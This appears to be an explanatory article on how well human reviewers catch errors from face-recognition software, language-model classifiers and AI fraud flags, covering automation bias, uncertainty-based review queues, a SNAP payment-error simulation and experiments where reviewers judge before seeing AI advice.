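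The volunteers also rejected 33% of the pairs that showed the same person, counting "not sure" as a rejection. At a border gate, that rate would mean stopping about 330 of every 1,000 honest travellers. The real figure would probably be lower, because Edakoth and colleagues chose the genuine pairs that the software found least alike, and because the test included a much larger share of mismatched pairs than a border gate would, which may have made volunteers suspicious. Still, the volunteers' success with false matches may partly reflect a reluctance to accept any match.

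Some algorithms seemed to produce mistakes that were harder to spot. In the strictest group of false matches, volunteers accepted between about 17% and 29%, depending on the algorithm. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that agencies should consider this when they choose software. The idea is sensible, but the study used only three pairs per algorithm in that group, so one pair of lookalikes could account for much of the difference, no matter how many volunteers judged it.

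The volunteers had clear photographs, no time limit and no idea what the algorithm had decided, so the study measures eyesight and judgment without automation bias. At work, trained examiners would probably do better than the volunteers, but police officers who know that the computer has found a match may do worse. Green cites a study of live face recognition in London, where officers judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

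### Which language-model outputs reach a reviewer

The volunteers saw every pair that the researchers wanted them to check. Agencies that use large language models to sort or summarise documents may instead send reviewers only the outputs that seem uncertain, in which case the reviewers' skill matters less than the rule for choosing which outputs they see.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested such a rule. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sorted 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, and Yorke compared its choices with those of human coders.

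Yorke ran the task with eight reasonable set-ups, which differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples. Their accuracy was almost the same, between 68.2% and 70.3%. The rule sent an output to a reviewer if a score extracted from the model, meant to reflect its certainty, fell below 0.99. It flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs, depending on the set-up. The table compares two set-ups, with counts calculated from Yorke's percentages.

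| | Default set-up | Model reasons step by step first |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that differ from the human coding | 365 | 378 |
| Outputs flagged for review | 432 | 11 |
| Differing outputs among those flagged | About 240 | About 6 |
| Differing outputs that no reviewer sees | About 125 | About 370 |

If the human coders were always right, perfect reviewers could correct about two-thirds of the mistakes in the first set-up and fewer than 2% in the second. An agency could cause this drop by changing a prompt, and its accuracy figures would barely change. The cause is probably technical, as the procedure may read the score from the wrong place in the text when the model reasons before answering. This flaw is specific to this rule, but an agency wouldn't discover it unless it checked its queue.

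Comparing several runs and reviewing only the disagreements would not solve the problem either, because on 191 questions all eight set-ups gave the same answer and the human coders gave a different one. The coders may have been wrong about some of these, since a question can concern two topics at once. Yorke did not observe any reviewers, so the results show the most that review could achieve but not how much it would achieve in practice.

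### A simulation that assumes good reviewers

The same gap affects a promising proposal for American food benefits. From October 2027, states that pay the wrong amount too often will have to cover part of the cost of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates ways for staff to check cases before payment. In one, a risk score picks the cases, and in another, a language model reads the file and points to a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. Using the score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the two.

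These are the main assumptions behind that figure:

- The AI flags 80% of the errors that are visible in the file.
- 80% of its flags are correct.
- A reviewer takes five minutes over a flag and corrects 80% of the real errors flagged.
- Without a flag, a reviewer takes ten minutes to check one part of a case and has a 50% chance of correcting the errors there.

The simulation therefore can't be evidence that reviewers catch 80% of errors. It assumes that 80% of visible errors are flagged and that staff correct 80% of the flagged errors they check, so staff who checked every flag would correct 64% of visible errors. If they corrected only half of the flagged errors, the figure would be 40%. Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions and found that the combined method stayed cheaper across a wide range, so the ranking of the methods is more dependable than the estimates of how many errors they would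 prevent.

Pointing to a discrepancy plausibly helps a reviewer more than a bare score does, because the reviewer can check the discrepancy against a document. But the combined method also builds in a kind of omission error, because once a case has a flag, staff check only the flag and don't look for other mistakes. An agency would also need to know how often reviewers accept a false flag and turn a correct payment into a wrong one.

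States could measure all this fairly cheaply. They already audit a random sample of SNAP cases in depth, interviewing recipients again and collecting new evidence, so they have files with known errors. They could give some of those files to reviewers who don't know the audit results, show AI flags to only some of them, and count the errors each group finds.

### Judging before seeing the advice

The best-known remedy is to make reviewers commit to a judgment before they see the system's output. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people in Spain. Each person read three criminal cases with witness statements that clearly pointed to guilt or innocence, and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. They also saw an assessment, supposedly from an AI system, that was right in the first two cases and contradicted the witnesses in the third.

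One group saw the AI's assessment, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The other group gave their own judgment first. The table shows what happened in the third case.

| | Saw the AI first (76 people) | Judged first (74 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment was right | 28 (37%) | 49 (66%) |
| Changed the AI's assessment to the right answer | 26 (34%) | 32 (43%) |
| Changed it to "medium" | 35 (46%) | 32 (43%) |
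| Accepted the wrong assessment | 15 (20%) | 10 (14%) |

The top row overstates the benefit of judging first because it compares people who had not yet seen the wrong advice with people who had. Once the group that judged first saw the advice, the number with the right answer fell from 49 to 32. That left them nine percentage points ahead of the other group at the same step, a difference that chance could easily explain.

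Few people in either group accepted the wrong assessment outright. Far more chose "medium" instead. An override rate would count everyone who chose "medium" as having corrected the computer, although their answer was still wrong. A benefit official might do something similar by doubting a fraud flag but suspending the payment until somebody else looks at it.

Seeing the AI's advice first helped when the advice was right. Of the people who saw it first, 63% judged both of the first two cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who had not yet seen it. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, confirmed that wrong advice sways people's judgments. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who had seen the AI's advice rated the probability of guilt at 28 out of 100 on average, compared with 18 among those who had not.

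Other experiments had somewhat more encouraging results when people made their own judgment before seeing the algorithm's. Agudo and colleagues describe another experiment by Green and Chen, in which people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. The most accurate group made their own prediction, saw the algorithm's, and then answered again. In a study of food choices, people who judged first were less likely to accept wrong AI advice, though some still did.

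An agency could get more from the method by keeping the official's first judgment. If that judgment disagreed with the software, a second official could look for new evidence, so the first wouldn't have to decide whether to back down. None of these experiments tested that arrangement. It would be expensive, because officials would have to work through every case without help. It would also intrude more on people's privacy, because officials would open the full file even where the software needed only two figures. Using it on a random sample would limit the cost and the intrusion, and would show how often the software and an unaided official disagree.

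Explanations have a weaker record, both in the Dutch police experiment and in the studies that Green cites. Officials may still need reasons, but an account of how a model weighs its data is hard to test. A flag that names two conflicting wage records gives the official something to look up.
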